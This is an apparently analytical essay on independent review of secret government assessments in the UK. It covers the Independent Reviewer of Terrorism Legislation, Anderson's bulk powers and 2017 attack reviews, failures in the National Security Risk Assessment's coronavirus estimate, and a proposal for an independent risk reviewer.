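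The two men argued that they were removed to leave the board without a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs for official business, and so keep Congress and the public uninformed. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, a district judge found the removals unlawful in May 2025 and ordered the government to reinstate both men. He reasoned that by creating an independent body, Congress had implicitly protected its members from dismissal without cause. On 1 July an appeals court suspended his order. It thought the government would probably win, because the president can normally dismiss such officers at will and the statute did not clearly limit that power.

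The appeals court then paused the case while the Supreme Court considered a similar one about the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the president by six votes to three, striking down a 91-year-old precedent that had stopped presidents from removing members of independent agencies (Hsu and Totenberg, 2026, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*).

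LeBlanc and Felten's case was still pending in mid-November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the appeals court to side with them. Four days later the court heard argument about removals from two little-known boards, probably including theirs, according to Birle (2026), in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*. The court does not seem to have ruled by early December. Even if Felten wins, he can no longer return to his old term, which ended no later than 29 January 2026. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028.

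British ministers seem never to have dismissed a Reviewer, but nothing in section 36 of the Terrorism Act 2006 stops them. They would also need to remove only one person, whereas the White House had to remove several. The American constitutional argument would not apply in Britain, where Parliament can restrict a minister's power of dismissal. It has done so for the Office for Budget Responsibility, where the Chancellor needs the consent of a committee of MPs to dismiss senior members.

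Parliament could give a risk reviewer the same protection, and should state it explicitly in the statute, since the American members lost their posts while judges argued about what Congress had implied. The statute would also need a rule for vacancies, because a minister who could not dismiss a troublesome reviewer might wait for the term to end and appoint nobody. The simplest rule would let one of the cleared specialists take over automatically until the government appointed someone.

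## How reviewers have tested secret evidence

Readers who cannot see a reviewer's evidence can still ask how the reviewer tested it. Anderson described his methods in unusual detail in two reports. In 2016, as Independent Reviewer, he tested the intelligence agencies' case for collecting data in bulk. In 2017, after he had left the post, he checked secret reviews by MI5 and the police of their own work.

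### The 2016 review of bulk powers

In the spring of 2016 Parliament was debating the Investigatory Powers Bill, which included four "bulk powers". These let the intelligence agencies collect large amounts of data, much of it about people not suspected of anything. Labour wanted independent evidence that MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, which gathers intelligence from communications, needed the powers, and the government asked Anderson to examine whether they did.

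In *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, Anderson (2016) explained that his remit was limited to whether the bulk powers produced useful results and whether other methods could have produced the same ones. Ministers left Parliament to decide on proportionality, the legal term for whether the results justified the intrusion into people's privacy. Anderson later wrote that he would have resisted a request to rule on proportionality, because conclusions that followed from evidence best served his office's reputation.

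He recruited three people who already held developed vetting clearance. Bob Nowill was a former director of technology and engineering at GCHQ who had since worked for BT. Gordon Meldrum had been director of intelligence at the National Crime Agency and was a demanding user of the agencies' reports. Cathryn McGahey was a barrister who, as a special advocate, had often challenged the government's secret evidence.

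The team first had to decide what made a power useful. In its published case for the powers, the government had sorted their benefits into categories that overlapped and did not always fit its own examples. Anderson asked the agencies to agree on better categories, and they proposed three stages of intelligence work: identifying a possible threat, understanding it and acting on it. He counted a power as useful in a given case if it had contributed significantly at any of these stages. He thought it simplistic to require that a power had stopped an attack on its own, since analysts nearly always combine several sources. That seems fair, but it made the test easier to pass, and the agencies under review had helped to write the test.

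Anderson put the burden of proof on the agencies. Earlier reviewers with security clearance had mostly found the powers useful, but he did not assume their findings were right.

The agencies supplied about 60 case studies. For many of them, the team read intelligence reports written at the time and questioned analysts who had worked on the operation. It met about 85 officials in all. Records made at the time are good evidence because their authors did not yet know how the case would end or that a reviewer would read them. The team checked some cases less thoroughly than others. It read the documents and questioned staff for nine of the 13 bulk interception cases. It could do neither for the other four, although Anderson already knew something about two of them. MI6 sent 24 short summaries about its use of personal datasets, and the team studied seven in detail.

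Anderson accepted that a few success stories, however well documented, could not establish a power's overall value. He therefore asked how often the agencies used each power and what had gone wrong. He also asked for internal papers discussing how useful the powers were, including any that would hurt the agencies' case. The request was apparently unprecedented, but the agencies gave him a large quantity of unredacted papers. In one, GCHQ referred to "shortcomings" in its hacking techniques in one area of work. In another, it praised bulk interception, but Anderson told readers that GCHQ had written that document for a spending round, when it had reason to be enthusiastic.

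The team also put outside critics' objections to the agencies. William Binney, a former technical director of the US National Security Agency, had told Parliament that bulk collection gave analysts so much data that they lost focus. GCHQ showed the team how it filtered out material at several stages. Anderson saw no sign that bulk collection was counterproductive, but he agreed with Binney that GCHQ needed to reduce the volume of data as quickly as possible.

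By early July, officials at the three agencies had spent more than 2,200 hours on the review. A risk reviewer who examined NSRA entries this closely could cover only some of them each year, and a small department might struggle to keep up with the questions.

### A kidnapping in Afghanistan

One of the published cases concerned hostages in Afghanistan. GCHQ searched communications data it had intercepted in bulk. Such data shows, for example, who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. The search allowed GCHQ to locate the hostages within 72 hours of the kidnapping. GCHQ then learned from the content of intercepted communications that the hostages' lives were in immediate danger, and the military rescued them.

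The team saw documents from the time and questioned staff who knew the operation. The power had clearly contributed to the result, so the main question was whether GCHQ could have managed without it. The team pressed GCHQ on why it had not applied for a warrant against the relevant phone or email address alone once it had identified it. GCHQ answered that targeted interception was not practicable in that location. It could have asked foreign phone companies for data, but they might have taken too long or refused. GCHQ could not have learned how urgent the danger was from communications data alone.

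Anderson concluded that without bulk interception one or more of the hostages would very probably have died before anyone could attempt a rescue. Readers cannot check this, but they can see which alternatives he considered and why he rejected them. As far as secrecy allowed, a risk reviewer could likewise describe the other estimates officials had considered for a disputed score and why they rejected them.

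### Findings on the four powers

Anderson found a "proven operational case" for three of the powers and a "distinct (though not yet proven)" case for the fourth.

| Power | What the agencies do | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception | Copy communications in transit, mainly to find threats overseas | Proven: vital across GCHQ's work, though encryption was slowly reducing its value outside cyber-defence |
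| Bulk acquisition | Obtain communications data, without content, from phone and internet companies | Proven: crucial, mainly for identifying and investigating suspects quickly |
| Bulk personal datasets | Keep and search databases about large numbers of people | Proven: very useful for identifying people, with alternatives that were often slower or more intrusive |
| Bulk equipment interference | Hack into many devices overseas | Not yet proven: likely to be useful, but in need of "very considerable caution" |

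The strength of the evidence varied. Just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reporting used data from bulk interception, and about 5 per cent used data from bulk acquisition. MI6 managers admitted that their agency could carry on without personal datasets, although its work would be less efficient and riskier. That admission did not help their case, so it makes their other claims about the datasets more believable.

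The agencies had never used bulk equipment interference, so the team had to rely on two real operations under a narrower hacking power, some hypothetical examples and GCHQ's internal plans. Ministers wanted all four powers in the bill, so the fact that Anderson did not call all four cases proven is some evidence that he was applying a real standard.

Anderson delivered the report on 7 August 2016, and the government published it 12 days later. According to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Bulk Powers Review* (2016), it was published unaltered, without redactions or a confidential annex, though officials had asked for minor changes when they checked the draft. Anderson had been tempted to add a classified annex because the summaries left out so much of the team's work, but he decided against it because the report was meant to inform a public debate and few participants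 could have read the annex.

### Criticism of the method

The campaign group Big Brother Watch's *David Anderson publishes his Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016) called the report "the most detailed examination of the bulk powers". But Liberty (2021), in its response to the report, complained that Anderson had failed to test whether the powers were necessary.

He had tested part of that question by asking whether other methods would have worked. But he avoided calling the powers "necessary", because readers might have thought he was also endorsing them as proportionate or desirable. Liberty was therefore right that he did not conclude whether they were necessary in the full sense.

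Liberty had also sent the team detailed objections during the review. In one counter-terrorism case, it argued that GCHQ could have found the plotters by tracing the contacts of known suspects. Anderson replied that this technique would not have led GCHQ to the email address it needed, because the extremists had used several means of communication to hide their activities. The government had left that detail out of its published account, so Liberty lost the argument because of a fact it could not have known. The case is a good reason to have a reviewer with security clearance who seeks out critics' arguments, since critics may think of alternatives that officials have not considered.

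Liberty also complained that choosing only team members who already had clearance favoured people with current or recent ties to state institutions. Two of the three members Anderson recruited had held senior posts in such institutions, although Nowill had left GCHQ more than ten years earlier. Anderson replied that the team could not have challenged GCHQ on technical matters without someone who knew its secret systems. He also considered Nowill independent-minded. Both sides have a point, though a permanent office could vet some complete outsiders in advance.

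A more serious weakness was that the agencies chose the cases, and nearly all were successes. Anderson acknowledged that he had seen only a small sample of their work. The agencies also could not tell him how often bulk interception failed, because analysts whose first search found nothing kept searching. He had the impression that the agencies found its value so obvious that they had never felt a need to measure it.

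A risk reviewer could fairly easily prevent departments from putting forward only their best work. The 2019 NSRA had only about 130 risks, so the reviewer could examine all the extreme risks over a few years, along with a random sample of the others.

### The 2017 assessment of MI5 and the police

Between March and June 2017, terrorists killed 36 people in attacks at Westminster, Manchester Arena, London Bridge and Finsbury Park. The heads of MI5 and the Metropolitan Police commissioned internal reviews of what their organisations had known beforehand and how they had handled that information, according to MI5's *Joint Review of Operational Processes in CT Investigations following recent terrorist attacks* (2017). On 28 June the Home Secretary appointed Anderson to check these reviews.

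He had stopped being the Independent Reviewer four months earlier, so his authority came from the Home Secretary's letter, not the terrorism statutes. The letter promised him any relevant information he wished to see. It also said he "may" write a public version, so publication was at his discretion, subject to security checks and the coroners' consent.

MI5 and the police reviewed their handling of the 2017 attacks in London and Manchester in nine secret documents, with 1,150 pages and 126 recommendations. They had the equivalent of 47 full-time staff on the reviews for 16 weeks. Anderson (2017), in *Attacks in London and Manchester, March-June 2017*, recorded that he spent 37 days checking the reviews and that three security-cleared helpers spent nine days between them. Assuming a five-day week, MI5 and the police did about 80 days of work for each day of outside checking.

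Anderson read successive drafts of the reviews and attended meetings, some a day long, where staff went through the decisions that might have changed the course of an investigation. He had a room to work in at MI5's headquarters and a pass that let him move freely around the building. He estimated he intervened many hundreds of times, for example to ask for proof of a claim or to challenge a statement that an error had made no difference. MI5 and the police acted on all his suggestions, wholly or in substantial part.

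Anderson and an inspector from the surveillance regulator also read every primary document that MI5 cited in its reviews of the attacks. They found that MI5 had generally represented the documents fairly, and suggested corrections in the rare cases where it had not. They could not check the police accounts in the same way, because the police had drawn on many separate databases and finished late. Anderson looked at some of the most important police documents and told readers which parts of his narrative he had not verified.

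Anderson also acknowledged what he could not judge. MI5 had twice received intelligence about the Manchester bomber, Salman Abedi, in the months before the attack, and had not appreciated its significance. MI5's reviewers concluded that MI5 would probably not have stopped the plot even if it had opened an investigation. Anderson declined to endorse this conclusion and agreed only that any answer was highly uncertain. He also doubted that his opinion was worth much on whether MI5 should take staff off urgent investigations to follow up more leads.

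Because he saw his role as limited, he did not interview the people who had made the decisions under review. Checking a report against its documents can miss what people thought but did not write down. A risk reviewer should therefore question the officials and experts who set a score, as well as read the file.

Anderson finished his public report on 2 November 2017, and the government published it on 5 December. He also sent a short secret assessment to the Prime Minister, the Home Secretary and Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. He told the public that this assessment covered legal and ethical issues raised by the proposed reforms.

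### Why the 2017 assessment is closer to the NSRA

In 2016 Anderson's team built its own assessment from the agencies' evidence. In 2017 he tested assessments that the institutions had written themselves. A risk reviewer would work much as he did in 2017, because departments write the NSRA and a reviewer with a few advisers could not redo all of it. But the reviewer could read drafts, attend the meetings where officials argue about scores, and check important claims against the original evidence.

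The drawback of working this closely with officials was that, by the end, Anderson was judging documents he had helped to improve. He acknowledged that he shared an interest with MI5 and the police in making them good. A risk reviewer could save a copy of each draft score before commenting on it, so that the published count of changed scores would include changes made to drafts.

Anderson did not recommend this kind of review in all circumstances. He warned that large institutions ordered to review themselves may respond by "going through the motions" or becoming defensive, and may treat an outsider who can only comment as an irritant. The outsider's reputation may also suffer from association with a process that others control.

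He thought it had worked in 2017 for two reasons. Several attacks in quick succession had shocked MI5 and the police into being open to radical change, and they were committed to the recommendations because they had written them. The second reason could apply to the NSRA, since officials who have corrected a score themselves are more likely to plan around it. The first usually would not, because departments revise the NSRA routinely, often for disasters that have never happened, and some will be tempted to change as little as possible.

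In January 2018 the Home Secretary asked Anderson to oversee and report on how MI5 and the police carried out the recommendations. He needed a new commission because he no longer held a permanent post. A reviewer of national risk assessments with a permanent post could follow up on the same entries in the next cycle without waiting for a minister to ask.

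## Reviewing a forecast compared with reviewing a law

When police use a terrorism law, they leave evidence. They record whom they arrest and how long they hold each person, judges hear challenges, and the Home Office publishes quarterly statistics. A Reviewer can study this evidence and ask whether officers are using a power properly. When officials estimate the probability of a rare disaster for the coming year, they get almost no such evidence, because the disaster usually doesn't happen, as everybody expected.

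Suppose one official puts the chance of a severe pandemic at 1 per cent a year and another puts it at 5 per cent. If the first is right, the probability of ten years without a pandemic is 0.99 to the power of ten, or about 90 per cent. If the second is right, it is about 60 per cent. A decade without a pandemic is likely on both estimates, so it is only weak evidence for the lower one. Someone who initially thought the two officials equally likely to be right would then favour the lower estimate by only 60 to 40. It would take about 73 years without a pandemic to favour it by 20 to 1.

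A pandemic would be stronger evidence, because it is five times as likely in any given year under the higher estimate. It still would not prove the lower estimate wrong, since events with a 1 per cent chance sometimes happen. The record helps even less with rarer disasters, because a decade without one is at least 99 per cent likely whether the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

A reviewer could learn more by checking many estimates together. If officials had given 40 unrelated risks a 1 per cent chance each year, about four should happen in ten years, and a dozen would suggest that the estimates were too low. But NSRA entries describe reasonable worst-case scenarios, so people would argue about whether a particular flood had been bad enough to count. A good record on storms would also be weak evidence that officials had judged the risk of nuclear war well.

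### Extensions of the Reviewer's remit

Governments have widened the Reviewer's work several times, and each known extension covered another statute. They added some laws in 2015 and the laws against hostile states later. Hall also reviewed sanctions rules under the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 and reported on them in December 2023. The Home Office plans to appoint Rupert Jones to do the same reviews for the Treasury and the Foreign Office. It says the job in his two main posts is to assess whether legislation is fair, effective and proportionate. Those criteria don't quite fit a forecast, which can be judged on how carefully it was made but hardly on whether it is proportionate.

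Anderson asked for a wider remit, mainly to cover immigration powers, and ministers refused. That remit would also have covered only laws. According to Anderson, the government refused partly because it was unsure where the Reviewer's job would end. Ministers with that concern would probably not add the NSRA to the existing Reviewer's job. A separate risk reviewer might worry them less, because the office would cover only one document and the evidence behind it.

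Anderson's "not yet proven" finding on a hacking power the agencies had never used seems to be the closest any Reviewer has come to judging a forecast. A risk reviewer would have to reach a similar finding on many extreme risks.

### Criticisms of the NSRA's method

The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning concluded in 2021 that the NSRA was not rigorous enough to justify the confidence people placed in it. One of the committee's main complaints was that officials looked only two years ahead. Roger Hargreaves of the Cabinet Office defended the two-year outlook, saying that officials become less sure of a risk's direction over longer periods. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

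A risk can look larger when it is assessed over a longer period. An event with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has about a 2 per cent chance within two years and a 14 per cent chance within fifteen. A minister could easily put off acting on a 2 per cent risk, although a new vaccine factory may take longer than two years to build. The committee wanted the whole assessment to cover five years, with a fifteen-year period added for unlikely, slow-moving and very serious risks. Officials have since adopted the five-year period, except for attacks.

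The committee also distrusted the grid of likelihood against impact. Some likelihood estimates, especially for attacks, could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so a risk's place on the grid might mean little. Sir John Beddington, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, said it was not meaningful to average the different kinds of harm into one impact score.

The grid was also least able to distinguish between risks at the extreme end, where mistakes do the most harm. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, an account of the NSRA's method, reproduces the scales from the 2020 public register. The top level for deaths started at just over 1,000, and the lowest likelihood band covered everything below 1 in 500 a year. An accident that killed 1,100 people would therefore reach the same level for deaths as a pandemic that killed 820,000, and an annual chance of 1 in 600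 would fall in the same band as one of 1 in 60,000.

Three past or serving chief scientific advisers told the committee that one scenario was often not enough, because the same risk can take very different forms. Witnesses also complained that the NSRA treated risks one at a time. Jim Hall, a professor of climate and environmental risks at Oxford, described tests in which 40 per cent of electricity failures caused other infrastructure to fail. He also said that floods directly threatened 15 per cent of homes, but 60 per cent depended on infrastructure that might flood. Officials who assess flooding and power cuts separately could miss much of the harm. Ian Lisk, of the Natural Hazards Partnership, said that no country had found a neat way to deal with this.

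### The coronavirus estimate

The method's best-known failure concerned new infectious diseases. Officials wrote in the 2017 public National Risk Register that an emerging disease, such as a new coronavirus, could cause up to 100 deaths. By 18 November 2021, the official count of deaths from Covid-19 in the UK had reached 166,730.

The classified figures were only slightly higher. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, on how well the country had prepared, compares them with the figures for pandemic influenza.

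| Edition | Deaths from an emerging disease | Deaths from pandemic influenza |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, classified | 200 | 750,000 |
| 2016, classified | 101 to 1,000 | 750,000 |
| 2017, public | up to 100 | 20,000 to 750,000 |
| 2019, classified | 200 | 820,000 |

The figure published in 2017 was just below the classified range from the year before. There may have been a good reason for the difference, but only someone who had both documents could have asked what it was.

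Officials based the figure of 200 deaths on the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that infected about 8,000 people worldwide and then died out. The 2014 entry, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released, assumed 2,000 cases and a death rate of up to 10 per cent. By 2019 the department had changed the scenario to a traveller arriving from the Middle East with MERS, a related virus that kills about 35 per cent of patients, according to the entry in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Emerging Infectious Disease* (2023). At that rate, 2,000 cases would mean 700 deaths, but the entry still gives 200.

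Anyone with a calculator could have found that mistake, and a reviewer could have found other weaknesses in the entry without knowing that Covid-19 was coming. Officials entered zero for the number of British people who would die or fall ill abroad, when they meant that they did not know. According to another page, also released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), neither the Foreign Office nor the health department had modelled this.

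The scientific advice was also much more cautious than the figures based on it. In February 2013 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, which advised the health department, called a new respiratory disease "likely" and "probable", but said it could not suggest any further estimate of likelihood or impact. Officials based the 2014 and 2016 scenarios on this advice but still assigned numbers to them.

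From 2008 to 2019, the national risk assessments repeatedly claimed that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for the plan but received only interim plans from two health agencies, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed. A reviewer could have asked for it in any of those years.

The biggest weakness of the 2019 coronavirus entry was its assumption that the outbreak would stay small. Officials expected infection control in hospitals to contain it, mostly within one region. For influenza, they assumed no countermeasures at all. They plotted both diseases on the same grid, although the coronavirus figure allowed for a successful response and the influenza figure did not. The coronavirus entry acknowledged that a wider outbreak was possible and that a new airborne virus might behave differently from earlier ones, but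 these doubts did not affect the estimated number of deaths.

In their defence, the officials meant the scenario as something to plan against, not as a prediction, and experts across the Western world agreed that influenza was the greatest danger. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible, told the inquiry that the unit lacked the capacity to develop many pandemic scenarios. The inquiry accepted that no government can foresee everything, but it considered a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable after SARS and MERS, and called the lack of such a scenario "a fundamental error".

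A risk reviewer might not have caught this. The 2019 entry scored 40 out of a possible 245 points for harm, including none out of 30 for damage to international order, and its overall impact score was a moderate 3. Because the error made the risk look smaller, a reviewer who looked closely only at risks that officials had rated extreme would have skipped it. This is another reason to include a random sample of lower-rated entries. A reviewer might also have asked the leading experts and been told that influenza was the main concern.

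### A worked pandemic entry

Anyone can make a rough estimate of pandemic deaths by multiplying three numbers. The UK has about 67 million people. If half of them caught a new virus, 33.5 million would be infected, and if 0.5 per cent of those died, there would be 167,500 deaths. The official count in November 2021 was very close to this, but only by coincidence, because lockdowns and vaccines had changed the real toll by then.

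A reviewer who found an estimate of 100 deaths in the NSRA could work out how many infections it implied. If 0.5 per cent of infected people die, 100 deaths means 20,000 infections, or about one person in 3,350. The reviewer could then ask what would stop the outbreak at that point.

If the department answered that health workers would trace and isolate contacts, the reviewer could ask how many contacts they could handle. The 2014 entry gives a figure of 100 contacts to follow up per confirmed case, so 20,000 cases would mean two million contacts. The reviewer could also ask how many tracers and laboratory tests the country had. If the department could not show that the country had enough of either, it would have no basis for assuming that the outbreak would stop at 20,000 cases.

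The reviewer could also ask what would happen if the response failed for a few weeks. Infections would grow from 20,000 to 33.5 million in fewer than eleven doublings, which would take less than two months if they doubled every five days and nothing slowed them. The spread would slow as people became immune or stayed at home, but a small outbreak could still become a very large one before most plans took effect.

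Varying the assumptions would show how far out the estimate of 100 deaths was. If only a tenth of the population caught the virus and one in a thousand of them died, there would still be 6,700 deaths. If 80 per cent caught it and 1 per cent of them died, there would be 536,000. To justify 100, officials would have to assume an extremely mild virus or have a very good reason to expect containment. A reviewer could also ask why they thought a new coronavirus could not infect half the population when they assumed in the same assessment that influenza could.

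These questions test whether the estimate of harm follows from assumptions that somebody is willing to defend. They do not require the reviewer to know how likely a pandemic is.

### The Royal Academy of Engineering's review

In January 2021, during the pandemic, the Cabinet Office commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the NSRA's method. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, this was the first external review of the assessment, and officials received the final report that September. The Academy later published its lessons and 13 recommendations.

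The Academy consulted more than 130 people and organisations who wrote or used the NSRA, studied how companies such as Shell and National Grid plan for uncertainty, and tested its ideas with officials in workshops. It drew on the 2019 NSRA, so it must have seen at least part of the classified document. But its task was to assess the method, and its published account does not describe checking individual scores against intelligence or other evidence. The UK Government called the work a "semi-independent review", which seems fair because the office under review had commissioned it.

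Many of the Academy's findings matched those of the Lords committee, which reported a few months later. The Academy wanted several scenarios for each risk, a study of how risks affect one another and a separate process for slow-moving problems. It also recommended a review of the NSRA's security classification, so that more outsiders could contribute. Secrecy had sometimes separated the people who analysed threats from the people who would have to respond to them.

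Its most radical proposal was to try replacing the usual grid with one that plots impact against preparedness. It argued that likelihood should not be the main basis for setting priorities, because officials cannot estimate it with much confidence across all risks. The inquiry agreed. This would suit a reviewer well, because preparedness is easier to check than likelihood. A reviewer can count protective masks, read a contingency plan or watch an exercise. But ministers still need some idea of likelihood, because without it they would have no reason to spend more on pandemics than on equally destructive asteroid strikes.

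The Academy said the government had followed many of its recommendations in the next NSRA. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register* (2023) also credits the review with changes to the NSRA and the public register, though the university employed the professor who led the review. For the 2022 edition, officials gave slow-moving risks their own process and wrote more general pandemic scenarios. They now revise the assessment more often and use more outside experts, as the Academy had recommended.

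The inquiry was less satisfied when it reported in July 2024. It found no apparent reference to connected risks in the 2022 NSRA, and complained that the government had not clearly explained how it would carry out the advice on multiple scenarios. Likelihood is still one of the two axes of the public grid, although the Cabinet Office's *Outbreak of an emerging infectious disease* now has error bars for both likelihood and impact.

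The review gives some support to both sides of the argument about a risk reviewer. Outsiders found serious faults in the method within nine months, apparently without a statutory basis and without testing the most secret evidence. But the Cabinet Office invited them only after a disaster, and nobody had the job of returning each year to check what had changed.

### The Butler Review

Outsiders have also judged secret assessments themselves, though after the event. In September 2002 Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which helped make the case for the invasion of March 2003. Investigators did not find the expected weapons. In 2004 Blair appointed a committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, to examine what had gone wrong.

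According to the National Archives' *Butler Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the committee had to compare pre-war intelligence with what investigators later found in Iraq. Its five members were all senior public figures. The Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004) lists the four besides Lord Butler as a former civil servant, two MPs and a retired soldier. The Liberal Democrats refused to take part because they thought the terms of reference too narrow.

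Butler's committee reported after five months. RFE/RL (2004) summarised the committee's finding that much of the intelligence was unreliable and that some had come from untried agents. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, had given warnings about the limits of the evidence, but the dossier left them out, so readers could have believed the intelligence was "fuller and firmer" than it was. Butler's committee also thought the dossier should not have included the claim that Iraq could use some of these weapons within 45 minutes. Blair told the Commons the same day that he fully accepted the conclusions (Hansard, 2004).

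None of the members was a weapons scientist, and most of their work did not require one. They asked who had supplied a claim, whether that person had been reliable before, and what happened to doubts about the claim before publication. A security-cleared reviewer could have asked the same questions in 2002, because the answers were already in the files. The coronavirus entry had a similar fault, because its text included doubts that its number did not reflect.

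Butler's committee had a large advantage because it knew the weapons had not turned up, so it knew which claims to distrust. A reviewer in 2002 might have found the same weak sources and still thought Iraq probably had weapons, as many people did. Investigators can also eventually check whether a country had weapons, but they cannot check whether the chance of a pandemic was 1 per cent, even after one has happened.

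### What a risk reviewer could test

A reviewer could begin by asking to see the list of rejected risks and the more likely scenario that stands in for each. The important question is whether preparations for that scenario would also work for the rejected risk. Before 2020, officials treated influenza as representative of all pandemics, so they gave too little thought to other capabilities, such as large-scale contact tracing.

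Tracing figures to their sources, as in the coronavirus case, mostly requires patient reading of documents. Testing the range around an estimate is harder, because experts who discuss a risk together may settle on a range that is too narrow. The reviewer could ask several of them for separate estimates before they meet. If one gives 1 in 20 and another 1 in 2,000, a published range of 1 to 5 per cent is too narrow.

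People outside government often cannot see disagreements within it. In October 2013 Sir Mark Walport, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, wrote to the Prime Minister that officials made too little use of the risk assessment in decisions about prevention. He raised this twice more in 2014, and later told the inquiry that he had begun "to sound like a broken record". In July 2019 Vallance wrote to Hammond that the method did not deal well enough with connected risks. She agreed that officials should explore the problem, but had not fixed it when the pandemic began. Both scientists had excellent access to the NSRA but no regular way to tell Parliament that officials had not acted on their advice. A risk reviewer could have told Parliament for them.

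The reviewer could also check whether officials treat similar risks consistently, both within the NSRA and across other documents. For example, UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) separately assesses some health risks over five years. If officials put one of those risks in a very different band in the NSRA, they should be able to explain why.

Pressure on a risk score is harder to detect. A department that owns a risk may prefer a low score if a high one would expose its lack of preparation, or a high score if it wants more money. The reviewer could compare the specialists' draft with the version that senior officials cleared, and ask what new evidence had arrived in between. If a score changed without new evidence, the reviewer would have reason to ask why, although the change alone would not prove that anyone had applied pressure.

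Even after all these tests, the reviewer could not report the true probability of an extreme risk. If officials say 5 per cent and the reviewer's advisers say 1 per cent, both figures may be defensible. In that case, the reviewer should state plainly in the report that the evidence does not show which is right, because ministers may otherwise treat approval of the reasoning as confirmation of the number.

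The reviewer also could not settle how much risk the country should accept. A 1 per cent yearly chance of 167,500 deaths is an average of 1,675 deaths a year, which helps ministers compare it with other dangers. They would still have to decide how much to spend on prevention and which services to cut to pay for it. Those decisions should stay with ministers because voters can remove them if they choose badly, but cannot remove a reviewer.

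### Whether a lawyer could do the job

A good barrister could have found most of the faults in the coronavirus entry. Barristers routinely compare a witness's figures with the documents, ask to see a plan that somebody claims exists, and notice when a confident conclusion relies on an expert who was unsure. They also know how to question specialists in fields they have only recently learned about. The Butler committee achieved a lot with general experience of government and no technical training.

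But a lawyer working alone would struggle to assess the assumption that mattered most, that infection control would contain the virus. The advisers would have to know how quickly respiratory viruses spread, whether people can pass them on before feeling ill, and which facts were well established and which were only the current consensus.

The existing office offers little guidance on how to staff a risk review. After the 2015 election, ministers gave Anderson about £50,000 a year extra for support, which he spent on three part-time advisers, by his account a law professor and two barristers. That made sense for reviewing statutes, but a risk reviewer with the same budget would probably do better to hire a statistician first, because every entry in a risk assessment contains a probability, and then bring in other scientists for particular risks.

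Scientists have blind spots too. Those who agreed on influenza were largely experts, and a panel of distinguished virologists might have confirmed their view. The Academy's panel of twelve included engineers, a Met Office scientist, a government adviser on nuclear science and a bank director, but nobody whose listed post was in medicine. It still recommended a wider range of scenarios, though by then the pandemic had made the need obvious. The inquiry has proposed teams of outside experts from scientific, economic and social fields to challenge official thinking, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. Members of such a mixed team are less likely to share one assumption.

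A former Government Chief Scientific Adviser leading the work would understand the NSRA, but might have approved the science in earlier editions and would then be reviewing his or her own judgements. An outsider who has assessed risk in another field, such as insurance or aviation safety, could be a better choice, as could a lawyer who is comfortable with numbers. The leader's profession probably matters less than whether he or she will keep asking where a figure came from and has colleagues who can judge the answer.

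## What the Reviewer's reports have changed

A reviewer who finds a mistake in an official estimate still has to get somebody to correct it. The Reviewer cannot order changes, and ministers may ignore a report once they have laid it before Parliament. Yet parts of terrorism law have changed at least partly because of Reviewers' reports. It is harder to say how much the reports contributed, because judges, MPs and campaigners were often asking for the same changes.

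### Acceptance and influence

A reviewer has influence if something turns out differently because of the review. It is much easier to count the recommendations that ministers say in their replies they accept, but that count can overstate or understate the reviewer's influence.

The count of accepted recommendations overstates what the reports have changed if ministers already intended to do what was recommended, or if the recommendation commits them to very little. A reviewer could raise the acceptance rate by making only undemanding recommendations. In the Home Office's *Response to the 2022 annual report* (2024), Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, accepted Hall's recommendation to consider a new offence of travelling abroad to support a banned organisation. She promised only that officials would assess what the offence might contain and whether the lack of one was preventing prosecutions.

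Anderson gave several reasons why the count can also be too low. He made some recommendations that he expected ministers to reject, such as letting people arrested under the Terrorism Act 2000 apply for bail. Ministers did reject that one, but the European Court of Human Rights was considering the same issue in 2014. He also hoped for a "root-and-branch review" of all anti-terrorism law. The government did not conduct one, but the Supreme Court cited the idea approvingly in 2013. Sometimes a reviewer recommends nothing because a law works well, and that finding may itself be useful.

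Some of the Reviewer's influence is private. In August 2015 Anderson wrote to the Home Office with his objections to its draft extremism bill, and he published 15 questions for MPs to ask if ministers introduced it. The government announced the bill in two Queen's Speeches but dropped it without publishing the text. Anderson could not tell how much his letter had mattered and claimed no particular credit, because he thought others who had seen the draft had probably disliked it too.

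### Advice that ministers simply took

In his first three years Anderson made 63 recommendations in nine reports. Twelve concerned the procedures for freezing terrorists' assets, and he recorded that the Treasury promptly accepted and carried out all of them. The subject was technical and attracted little public attention, so the Treasury probably took little political risk by agreeing.

The Reviewer's 2016 report on bulk powers made one recommendation, for a panel of independent experts to advise on changing technology and on how the intelligence agencies could intrude less on privacy. Parliament included the panel in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016.

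Anderson had less success with his annual reports on terrorism law. The Home Office took 14 months to respond formally to the one he published in September 2015, and he called the response "a mixed bag".

### Port stops

In 2011 Anderson recommended that the government consult the public on 14 features of the police's Schedule 7 power to detain travellers at ports without suspicion. According to Anderson, all but one had changed by 2016, though by a variety of routes.

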